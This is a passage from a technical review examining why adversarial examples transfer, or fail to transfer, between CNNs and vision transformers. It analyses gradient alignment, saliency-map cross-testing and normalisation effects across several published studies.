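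Liu and colleagues' pictures raise another difficulty for the map explanation. They report that random resizing, changing brightness and mixing in other photographs barely altered ResNet-18's map, while shuffling blocks often moved it to areas outside the object. Yet in Dong and colleagues' experiments, random resizing raised transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 to 73.8 per cent, compared with 47.1 per cent for a momentum attack. Shuffling blocks did best in Wang and colleagues' comparison. These pictures suggest that an attack can transfer much better without moving the map, and that it can also transfer better when the map moves off the object.

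A fairer test would give every attack the same number of copies and the same amount of smoothing, and vary only how far the transformations move the saliency map. If the attacks that moved the map towards the target's regions still transferred better, that would support the explanation. The evidence would be stronger if the effect also held for individual images, with the target's regions measured before the attack.

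### Attacks that use integrated gradients

Some attacks use a saliency method directly, following integrated gradients instead of the ordinary input gradient. Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed one in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks via Momentum Integrated Gradients*, and MuMoDIG, from December 2024, is another. The usual argument for why such attacks should transfer is that integrated gradients are implementation invariant, meaning that two networks that give the same output for every input also have the same integrated gradients, whatever their internal design.

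The property holds, but like the proof by Gupta and colleagues, it covers only networks that compute exactly the same function, which a CNN and a ViT do not. Networks that agree on ordinary photographs can still have completely different maps. Suppose an image has two pixels with values x₁ and x₂, and network A's score is x₁ while network B's is x₂. Both networks give 0 for a black image and 1 for a white one, but with a black baseline, A's integrated gradients for the white image are (1, 0) and B's are (0, 1).

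Implementation invariance also can't explain why integrated gradients would work better than ordinary input gradients, because both have this property. A derivative with respect to a pixel depends only on how the output changes with that pixel, so two networks that compute the same function have the same input gradients.

Averaging is a simpler explanation here as well. With a black baseline, integrated gradients average the gradients over progressively darker copies of the image, then multiply by brightness. Brightness is never negative, so the multiplication sets the derivatives of black pixels to zero and leaves the signs of the others unchanged. A one-step attack that uses only the signs would therefore be almost the same as one that averages the gradients of darker copies. With momentum, the sizes of the derivatives matter more, because the attack adds up gradients from different steps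 before taking the sign.

The attack that Wang and colleagues tested with copies of the image at different brightness levels does nearly this without a saliency method. Chen and colleagues describe it as repeatedly halving the pixel values and using the gradients of the resulting copies. It outperformed random resizing in Wang and colleagues' tests on ordinary CNNs.

Zhang and colleagues used eight source networks together to test Ma and colleagues' integrated-gradients attack against five defences and Google's image-recognition service. Another attack, which steadies its direction by sampling gradients at random points near the image, did better against four of the defences and fooled Google's service 73 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for Ma and colleagues' attack. Sampling nearby points can work at least as well as following a path designed for saliency maps, although this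 comparison did not measure transfer from a single CNN to a ViT.

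## Input gradients compared by number

Most published side-by-side saliency maps came without a measure of how much they agreed. Gradient alignment is such a measure, and it uses the sign and size of every derivative, which many maps omit. The first-order calculation relates alignment to how well small perturbations transfer, so several researchers have compared alignment with measured transfer rates.

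### Nearly orthogonal gradients

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared five CNNs trained on ImageNet: three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. On 100 images that all five classified correctly, the average cosine between two networks' gradients was between 0.01 and 0.04, so the gradients were almost at right angles. These values are still well above the roughly 0.003 typical of random directions.

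They also ran untargeted attacks with two sizes of perturbation, which changed a typical colour value by about 1.3 or 23 out of 255. The table groups the ten pairs of networks by cosine and averages the transfer rates over both directions.

| Pairs of networks | Cosine | Transfer, small change | Transfer, large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 with ResNet-152 | 0.04 | 15% | 84% |
| ResNet-50 with the other ResNets | 0.03 | 10% | 80% |
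| VGG-16 with the other four networks | 0.02 | 9% | 82% |
| GoogLeNet with the ResNets | 0.01 | 3% | 75% |

With small perturbations, transfer fell with the cosine, as the first-order calculation predicts, but the differences were only a few images in each test. Large perturbations usually transferred even between networks with nearly orthogonal gradients. Random noise of about the same size caused errors on only 14 to 33 per cent of images, depending on the network.

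Alignment explains little of the variation that remains at the larger size. Examples made on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet 89 per cent of the time, but those made on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 61 per cent of the time, even though the cosine is the same in both directions. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had the highest average transfer of any pair, 88 per cent, with a cosine of 0.02.

The straight-line approximation probably fails over such large changes. For a photograph of an anemone fish, Liu and colleagues plotted how five networks' labels changed along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction. The boundaries of the correct label lined up well across the networks, and all were closer along the gradient than along the random direction. Moving backwards along the gradient at first makes VGG-16 more confident, but it also led to a mistake much sooner than the random direction did. A perturbation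 this large can therefore harm a network even if the alignment is negative. VGG-16 also had a small pocket of wrong labels inside the correct region, which the other networks lacked, so a small perturbation that ends up there fools only VGG-16.

An untargeted attack on four of the networks together fooled the fifth at least 94 per cent of the time, with a typical change of about 17 steps. Networks with nearly orthogonal gradients can therefore still share a large vulnerability. But when an attack on a single network aimed for a chosen wrong label, another network gave that label at most 4 per cent of the time. Because the networks rarely made the same mistake, the high untargeted rates are weak evidence that they use the same features to recognise particular classes.

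### Why the agreement is partly built in

Demontis and colleagues tested the relationship on simpler classifiers that told handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 digits and repeated the experiment ten times. The models included linear classifiers, support vector machines and small neural networks, each in a simpler and a more complex version.

For every pair, they averaged the gradient alignment over unaltered test images and compared it with two quantities. One was the correlation between the perturbation found by attacking the source and the one found by attacking the target. The other was the target's error rate under the transferred attack divided by its error rate under a direct attack. Alignment had a statistically significant correlation with both, and experiments on detecting Android malware gave similar results.

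These correlations confirm that the first-order approximation is useful, but they are not independent evidence about features. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, and the most damaging perturbation of a given length points along it, so comparing two such classifiers' perturbations is nearly the same as comparing their gradients. By construction, the cosine also estimates the share of a direct attack's effect that remains after transfer, and the ratio of error rates is close to that share.

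The same circularity affects studies of neural networks. A gradient attack follows the source's gradient, which is one of the two that the cosine compares, so alignment and transfer agree partly because of how the attack works. An attack that only observes the source's outputs would not remove the problem entirely, because it also has to find changes that the source is sensitive to.

Even if gradient alignment perfectly predicted transfer between CNNs and ViTs, this would show that the two families are sensitive to different pixel changes, but not whether one relies on texture and the other on outlines, or whether architecture or training made them different. Waseda and colleagues showed with linear classifiers that two models can use exactly the same features and still have only partly aligned gradients.

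Experiments that deliberately change gradient alignment give better evidence that it affects transfer. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes 16 pairs of LeNets, which are small, early CNNs, trained on handwritten digits. Eight pairs were trained to have parallel gradients and eight to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92 per cent for the parallel pairs and 17 per cent for the perpendicular ones. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports that transfer also fell as gradients became less aligned in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

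The extra training goal may also have changed other things, such as the size of the gradients. But the LeNets all had the same design and were trained on the same digits, so low alignment between a CNN and a ViT does not by itself show that architecture is responsible.

### Adversarial Sensitivity Maps

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, studied adversarially trained networks and purifiers, which clean an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. They began with the usual measure, the average cosine between two models' loss gradients, but found it inadequate because some purifiers, such as JPEG compression, are not differentiable, and others involve randomness that makes their gradients unstable. They also objected that the cosine treats every pixel as an active contributor, although adversarially trained networks have gradients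 close to zero at many pixels. This objection is less convincing, because each pixel contributes the product of the two models' derivatives at that pixel, so a pixel with a tiny derivative usually adds little to the cosine.

Their alternative, the Adversarial Sensitivity Map, keeps only three values. For a classifier, they build and compare the maps as follows:

1. Compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each colour value of each pixel.
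2. Replace the derivative with 0 if its size is at most 0.00001, and otherwise with +1 or −1 according to its sign.
3. Compute the cosine between two networks' maps of the same image.
4. Average the cosines over 100 images that all the compared models classify correctly.

If the maps have n₁ and n₂ non-zero entries, and a of the positions where both are non-zero agree in sign while d disagree, the cosine is

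(a − d) / √(n₁n₂)

For example, suppose each map has 1,000 non-zero entries, and 400 of them are in positions where both maps are non-zero. If 300 of those agree in sign and 100 disagree, the similarity is 0.2.

Because the threshold is fixed, the result depends on the scale of the gradients. A network that is extremely confident in the correct label has a loss close to zero and usually a tiny gradient, so its map can be nearly empty even if a slightly larger perturbation would fool the network. Ordinary cosine similarity avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the size of either gradient.

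For purifiers, Wang and colleagues use the response to random noise instead. They add each of five noise patterns to an image, average the purified output over ten runs per pattern, and compare each average with the output for the unaltered image. A colour value gets 0 if no pattern changes it much, −1 if every pattern changes it noticeably in the same direction even though the noise there had both signs, and +1 otherwise. A +1 means that an attacker might still be able to use the value. The researchers then compare the maps using the same cosine similarity.

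In these maps, agreement about a smoothed area (−1) counts as much as agreement about a sensitive one (+1). Suppose two purifiers, independently of each other, each give −1 to 80 per cent of the values and +1 to the rest. They would agree on 68 per cent of the values and disagree on 32 per cent, for a similarity of 0.36. So a positive similarity doesn't necessarily mean that two purifiers share weak points.

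### How well the maps track transfer

The classifiers were a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt-B, a ViT-B and a Swin-B, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. Map similarity was near zero for every pair that included a standard network but consistently positive among the adversarially trained ones. Wang and colleagues compared these similarities with untargeted transfer rates at a perturbation budget of 4/255. They divided each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the target, so that a target that was hard to attack in general would not look unrelated to the source.

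Among the adversarially trained networks, this ratio was between about 10 and 32 per cent. From the standard ResNet-50 to its adversarially trained version, which has the same architecture, it was about 1 per cent. The maps therefore distinguish two groups that also differ in transfer. But the groups also differ in adversarial training, which could affect map similarity and transfer in different ways. Within the adversarially trained group, architecture predicted transfer poorly. The ResNet-50 misclassified 6.8 per cent of the examples from ConvNeXt-B, another CNN, compared with 7.4 per cent from ViT-B and 7.0 per cent from Swin-B, which are both transformers.

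A similar contrast appeared in systems that answer questions about pictures, which used four versions of the same transformer, ViT-L/14, to process the image. Examples made on the standard version fooled the three adversarially trained versions at most 0.6 per cent of the time, while examples made on one of those three fooled the other two 6.0 to 11.8 per cent of the time.

The maps explain transfer from adversarially trained networks to standard ones less well. At a budget of 16/255, examples made on the adversarially trained Swin-B fooled the standard ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B between 68 and 79 per cent of the time, although map similarity between the two groups was near zero. Wang and colleagues warn that such a large budget may damage the image, but the size of the perturbation can't be the whole explanation, because a plain attack with the same budget on the standard ResNet-50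 fooled the other standard networks less than 9 per cent of the time.

They also suggest that adversarially trained networks make better sources because their maps mark fewer, more concentrated places, which standard networks are also sensitive to. This may be right, but the similarity score alone does not show how many places each map marks.

All the purifier pairs had positive similarity, but transfer between them varied widely. Examples made through an averaging filter fooled a system with a Gaussian filter every time, but fooled one with DiffPure, a diffusion-based purifier, only 7.4 per cent of the time. The source and target systems used the same ResNet-50 classifier after the purifier, which may partly explain high transfer.

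### Fifty fly-vision models and six CNNs

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compared gradients and transfer using six CNNs and 50 trained versions of flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose connections follow a real fly's anatomy. The CNNs learned the same task as flyvis, estimating how things move across the field of view. There were two CNNs at each of three sizes, trained from different random seeds.

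The attacks altered short films of moving stripes. An attack succeeded if the model's estimate of the stripes' direction was wrong by more than 90 degrees. Dhawan measured transfer both with roughly the smallest budget that fooled each source model and with the same budget for every source model at a given stripe contrast. The results are averages over two contrasts and two directions of movement.

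| Source → target | Transfer, smallest budget for the source | Transfer, fixed budget | Mean gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly model → fly model | 15% | 61% | 0.14 |
| CNN → CNN of the same size | 29% | 50% | −0.08 |
| CNN → CNN of another size | 27% | 43% | 0.03 |
| Fly model → CNN | 11% | 45% | −0.005 |
| CNN → fly model | 11% | 25% | −0.005 |

With the smallest budgets, attacks transferred better between CNNs of the same size than between fly models, but with the fixed budget they transferred worse. Dhawan gives no cause for this, but the budgets may explain it. The fixed budget was 32 per cent of the stripes' contrast. That was about 1.4 times the amount needed to fool a typical fly model (about 23 per cent), about 2.5 times the amount for a typical CNN of the smallest size (13 per cent), and 1.3 to 1.5 times the amount for the larger CNNs.

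Suppose that perturbations just large enough to fool their source model always take another fly model 80 per cent of the way to a mistake. None of them transfer, but all of them do when they are 1.4 times as large, because 80 × 1.4 = 112. Suppose also that, between CNNs, such perturbations take the target 110 per cent of the way in half of the pairs and 20 per cent in the other half. Half of them transfer at either size. Attacks then transfer more often between CNNs at the smaller size and between fly models at the larger size, because a larger budget helps most where many attacks have narrowly failed. Measuring transfer at several multiples of the smallest budget that fools each source would show whether the real models follow this pattern.

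The reversal could also be partly chance. The same-size CNN results come from only three pairs of networks, each tested in two directions of transfer under four conditions. Of these 24 outcomes, 7 were successes with the smallest budgets and 12 with the fixed budget. Dhawan therefore treats the rates as descriptive.

The gradient cosines don't predict these results well. The same-size CNNs had a negative average cosine but still fooled one another half the time with the fixed budget. Fly models fooled CNNs more often than CNNs fooled fly models, although the cosine is the same in both directions. The first-order approximation has limits, and an average cosine can hide large differences between pairs.

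Dhawan also used hierarchical clustering, which groups the most similar models, on the transfer rates and on the gradient cosines. Neither clustering separated the fly models from the CNNs, although the average cosine was higher among the fly models. Even a clean separation would not have shown that the fly's wiring was responsible, because the fly models also have recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, and they trained for 250,000 steps, compared with 30,000 for the CNNs.

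## Testing one network with another network's saliency map

Gradient alignment compares how two networks respond to tiny changes. Another comparison tests whether the parts of an image that matter most to one network are enough for the other to recognise it. Jiang and colleagues call this cross-testing and applied it to 19 networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

### How cross-testing works

To test network B with network A's map, they took these steps:

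1. Compute a saliency map for network A. The main experiments used iGOS++, the masking method with a 28-by-28 grid.
2. Run an insertion test on network B, restoring the pixels of a blurred image in the order of A's map.
3. Take the area under the curve of B's confidence against the share of pixels restored.
4. Average the areas over all the images and normalise the result.

If s is the average area, t is B's average confidence on the original images and b is its average confidence on the fully blurred ones, the normalised score is

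(s − b) / (t − b)

This allows for the fact that some networks are more confident than others in general.

Suppose B's confidence is 0.1 on a blurred bird, 0.7 once a quarter of the pixels are restored, and 0.9 from the halfway point on. The averages over the four quarters of the curve are 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, so the area is 0.75. With b = 0.1 and t = 0.9, the score is 0.65/0.8, or about 0.81.

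If B's confidence had risen in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.9, the score would still have been 0.5. A map can therefore score well above zero without picking out anything important. Jiang and colleagues give no scores in their tables for pixels restored in random order, so it is unclear how much of a typical score comes from the map. Scores can also exceed 1, because a network is sometimes more confident about part of an image than about the whole.

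### Five groups

Jiang and colleagues plotted the networks so that those with similar scores lay close together, and described five rough groups:

- older CNNs (VGG19 and an early ResNet-50);
- newer CNNs (three ResNet-50s trained with stronger data augmentation);
- ConvNeXt-T, a CNN redesigned along the lines of a transformer, and its variants;
- transformers trained without distillation (Swin-T and its variants, Nest-T, DeiT-S and PiT-S);
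- transformers distilled from a CNN.

They concluded that CNNs, transformers and ConvNeXts use different visual features. The table gives some of the scores behind the plot.

| Map from | Tested on VGG19 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
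| Swin-T | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| DeiT-S | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.01 |

The newer groups mostly scored around 0.8 on one another's maps. Maps from the older CNNs worked well on every network, but ConvNeXt-T's maps worked poorly on the older CNNs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the older CNNs use fewer features, which are probably a subset of those the newer networks use. For example, if VGG19 recognises a bird only by its beak and ConvNeXt-T recognises it by either the beak or the wing, VGG19's map will reveal the beak, which both networks can use. ConvNeXt-T's map might reveal the wing first, which VGG19 can't use.

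The scores support the division into families less clearly than the plot does. Swin-T did better with VGG19's maps (0.82) than with maps from DeiT-S (0.79) or Nest-T (0.75), although both are transformers like Swin-T. ConvNeXt-T did better with VGG19's maps than with maps (0.80) from a ConvNeXt identical to it except for smaller filters. If networks in the same family mainly used the same regions, we would expect both networks to do better with maps from their own family.

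Some maps may be more useful to every network, which could hide similarities within a family of networks. We can allow for this by comparing how much each network's score changes when one map replaces another. Replacing VGG19's maps with DeiT-S's lowered the early ResNet-50's score by 0.12 and Swin-T's score by only 0.04, and slightly raised PiT-S's score. This is better evidence that transformers have something in common. But one of the newer ResNet-50s lost only 0.07, so part of the early ResNet-50's loss probably comes from its older training rather than from being a CNN.

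Jiang and colleagues also compared copies of the same architecture trained from different random starting points, a necessary baseline for such a study. The average scores were 0.87 for Swin-T, 0.93 for DeiT-S and 0.89 for a newer ResNet-50. These averages may include each copy's score on its own map. If Swin-T's average covers all nine pairings of three copies, and each copy scores 0.94 on its own map, the six pairings of different copies average about 0.83. That would also explain the large reported standard deviation (0.052). Swin-T would then score hardly higher with maps from another Swin-T copy than with maps from VGG19.

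### When the map is to blame

A low score can also mean that the saliency method works badly on network A. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on eight networks and reports that a method's performance depends strongly on the architecture, and that rankings of methods on CNNs don't reliably hold for transformers.

In supplementary tests, Jiang and colleagues repeated the cross-testing with Score-CAM, which weights a network's activation maps by their effect on its output instead of by gradients. ConvNeXt-T then scored 0.63 on its own saliency maps and 0.75 on VGG19's. The same reversal occurred with iGOS++ when they replaced the blurred background with a uniform one (0.68 against 0.71). ConvNeXt-T can't rely more on VGG19's features than on its own, so its saliency maps in these tests must have been poor guides to the features it uses.

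In the main test, ConvNeXt-T's maps worked very well on ConvNeXt-T, but this could partly be because iGOS++ adjusts each mask to one network and one image. Such a mask may exploit quirks of that network, much as an attack can overfit its source. *Learn to Rank* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It trained a separate network to produce saliency maps for one ViT, then used them on another. These maps lost less of their accuracy than maps optimised separately for each image. The drop in score between two networks therefore depends on how the map was made as well as on the features the networks share.

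### Revealing a region and disturbing it

Cross-testing shows which features are sufficient for recognition, whereas an attack has to prevent recognition, so a better cross-testing score can accompany worse transfer. Take again a network that recognises a bird only by its beak and another that can use either the beak or the wing. The first network's map works well on the second. But an attack on the first need only disturb the beak, so the second can still recognise the bird by its wing. An attack on the second has to disturb both, so it will also fool the first. Attacks therefore transfer worse from the first network to the second, even though the cross-testing score is better in that direction.

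Jiang and colleagues also ran cross-testing in reverse, hiding the most important pixels first, which is closer to what an attack does. Here a lower score means the network lost confidence sooner. VGG19 scored 0.17 when they hid the regions marked by Swin-T's maps, and Swin-T scored 0.25 when they hid those marked by VGG19's. Swin-T's maps were therefore better at disrupting VGG19 than VGG19's maps were at disrupting Swin-T, although VGG19's maps were better at helping the other network recognise the image.

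This fits the example of the beak and the wing. It also matches the direction of the asymmetry Mahmood and colleagues found on ImageNet, where attacks transferred better from ViT-B-16 to ResNet-50 than the other way. However, VGG19 may just lose confidence more easily when any part of an image is missing. Hiding a region also removes everything in it, while an adversarial perturbation leaves the beak visible.

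### Counting partial explanations

In their other method, Jiang and colleagues examined how a network combines the parts of an image. They started from the minimal sets of squares that preserve the network's confidence, which they call minimal sufficient explanations. They then hid one more square at a time, following every branch until the confidence fell below half of its value for the full image. They counted how many of the resulting smaller sets, which they call sub-explanations, kept at least half of the full-image confidence.

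A network that adds up evidence from many parts will have many sub-explanations, because losing one square lowers its confidence only a little. Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour compositional. Other networks have few sub-explanations because they need nearly every square in a set, although they may be able to use any of several sets. The paper calls this disjunctive. The table shows the average number of sub-explanations per image for two ways of filling in the hidden squares.

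| Network | Squares per set, blurred | Sub-explanations, blurred | Squares per set, uniform | Sub-explanations, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.3 | 297 | 7.7 | 234 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 6.1 | 5,360 | 7.0 | 769 |
| Swin-T | 8.0 | 7,268 | 7.0 | 1,374 |
| LeViT-256 (distilled) | 5.5 | 254 | 6.3 | 235 |

With a blurred background, ConvNeXt-T had 18 times as many sub-explanations as ResNet-50, but with a uniform one it had only about three times as many. ConvNeXt-T had more in both cases, so the difference is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the background. For the number of squares needed, even the order changed, with Swin-T needing more than ResNet-50 on a blurred background and fewer on a uniform one.

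The averages may also hide large differences between images. A set of 7 squares has 126 smaller subsets, while a set of 12 has 4,094, so a few images with large sets can account for most of the subsets counted.

### The effect of normalisation

ConvNeXt-T is a CNN but has about as many sub-explanations as a transformer, so attention can't be the reason for the high counts. To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues changed the designs of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T one step at a time. They first used smaller filters in ConvNeXt-T and smaller attention windows in the first two stages of Swin-T, so that each layer combined information from a smaller area. This cut the counts by about 40 per cent.

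They then replaced the layer normalisation in these reduced networks. Normalisation rescales a network's activations to keep them in a convenient range. Each layer has many channels, one for each pattern it detects. Batch normalisation, common in CNNs, rescales each channel separately, using its values across many images. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, rescales all the channels of one image together. Group normalisation also works on one image, but rescales its channels in groups.

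| Reduced network | Layer normalisation | Group normalisation | Batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 3,090 | 7,477 | 673 |
| Swin-T | 4,276 | 7,039 | 943 |

Changing from layer to batch normalisation removed about 78 per cent of the sub-explanations in both networks but lowered their accuracy by only half a percentage point. Jiang and colleagues suggest that with batch normalisation a few very strong channels can dominate the decision, so confidence falls sharply when the squares that activate them disappear. They found that the top channels in the last block had much stronger activations under batch normalisation, which is consistent with this explanation.

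Training can have an equally large effect. DeiT-S had 2,408 sub-explanations, but the version distilled from a CNN had only 468.

A difference between a CNN and a transformer may therefore not come from what defines either architecture. Swin-T lost most of its sub-explanations when its normalisation changed, even though it kept its attention layers. Someone who compared only the early ResNet-50 with Swin-T would probably have attributed the difference in counts to self-attention. Similarly, a CNN's adversarial examples could fail on a ViT because of a component that usually comes with one architecture but isn't essential to it.

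Jiang and colleagues did not measure adversarial transfer, so their results do not directly show whether normalisation affects it. They suggest, as an intuition, that relying on a few local features might make a network easier to attack. There are two reasons to doubt that normalisation explains the difference between families. In cross-testing, the versions of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T with batch normalisation stayed in their original groups, so the change affected how these networks combined regions more than which regions they used. And when Hwang and colleagues grouped 69 networks by how well attacks transferred between them, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation ended up with the ResNets that use batch normalisation.

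### Saliency groups and transfer groups

If cross-testing captures the differences that matter for transfer, the groups it produces should resemble those of Hwang and colleagues. Only five networks allow a reasonable comparison, because their selection criteria exclude the distilled networks, VGG19 and the early ResNet-50.

| Network | Group in cross-testing | Group in attack transfer |
|---|---|---|
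| ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXts | With Swin-T and Nest-T |
| Swin-T | Transformers | With ConvNeXt-T and Nest-T |
| Nest-T | Transformers | With ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T |
| DeiT-S | Transformers | With ViT-S |
| PiT-S | Transformers | With neither DeiT-S nor Swin-T |

The five networks form ten pairs, and the two studies agree on only three of them. Both group Swin-T with Nest-T, and both separate ConvNeXt-T from DeiT-S and from PiT-S. Randomly shuffling the group labels would produce agreement on four or five pairs on average. Five networks are too few to show that the two kinds of similarity are unrelated, but these results don't support the idea that attacks transfer between networks with similar saliency maps.

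Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers drew the groups. Jiang and colleagues outlined theirs roughly on a plot, while Hwang and colleagues used an algorithm with the number of groups fixed at ten. The cross-testing scores don't strongly support the saliency groups either. Averaged over both directions, the score for Swin-T with Nest-T is 0.77, the same as for Swin-T with ConvNeXt-T or VGG19.

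Another reason may lie in the networks' input layers, which Hwang and colleagues found to matter for transfer. Nest-T, like ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, cuts the image into 4-by-4-pixel patches, whereas DeiT-S uses 16-by-16 patches and PiT-S uses overlapping ones. Each cell of the 28-by-28 saliency map covers 8 by 8 pixels, or four of the small patches, so the map can't show how a network responds to patterns within a patch. Transfer may depend on these patterns even when two networks use the same parts of the object.

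### Smaller regions

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, criticised the use of fixed squares and a confidence threshold. If a network gives the correct class a confidence of 0.3, a set of squares that gives it 0.27 passes the 90 per cent threshold, even if another class now gets 0.5. They instead looked for small sets of pixels that reproduce the network's original top class when every other pixel is set to a fixed value.

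The comparison used 15 networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with the Dice coefficient as the measure of overlap. The coefficient is twice the number of pixels two sets share, divided by the sets' combined size, so identical sets score 1. For the most accurate network of each design, the average overlap on correctly classified images was between 0.14 and 0.30.

ConvNeXt is a CNN, but it overlapped more with two transformers, ViT Large (0.30) and EVA Giant (0.29), than with ResNet152 (0.16), another CNN. The overlaps therefore don't follow the division between CNNs and transformers. They are closer to the transfer groups, one of which also includes a ConvNeXt and transformers. But ConvNeXt and the transformers were larger than the other networks and differed from them in pretraining, which could also explain the similarity.

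The low overlaps also partly reflect the different sizes of the sets. EVA Giant needed about 5 per cent of the image on average, and Inception V4 needed 23 per cent. Two sets of these sizes could have a Dice coefficient of at most 0.38, even if the smaller lay entirely inside the larger, so the pair's average of 0.14 is less extreme than it looks.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) also found that different architectures often need different regions of an image. Its method searches for a small mask that keeps a chosen output nearly unchanged when a mixture of blurred and distorted content replaces the rest of the image. That output could be the probability of a class, the ViT's class token or its representation of the patches, and each choice produced a different map for the same network. Two networks' maps may therefore differ because the preserved outputs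 aren't equivalent, even if the networks use the same evidence to name the object.

### Measuring both on the same networks

To learn whether sharing important regions helps attacks transfer, researchers would have to run both cross-testing and attacks on the same networks. Dhawan and, separately, Wang and colleagues measured transfer and compared sensitivity numerically, and *Defense That Attacks* combined transfer rates with a few saliency maps, but none of these comparisons tests whether the regions one network needs are enough for another.

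The altered ConvNeXts and Swins would suit such a study because they separate normalisation from the rest of the architecture. If attacks transferred well between a Swin-T with layer normalisation and one with batch normalisation, but poorly from either to a ConvNeXt-T, normalisation would be an unlikely cause of poor transfer. If attacks transferred better between networks with the same normalisation than between networks of the same family, the usual explanation that CNNs and transformers rely on different features would need revising. Comparing the results image by image would also show whether attacks transfer more often when both networks depend on the same part of the picture.
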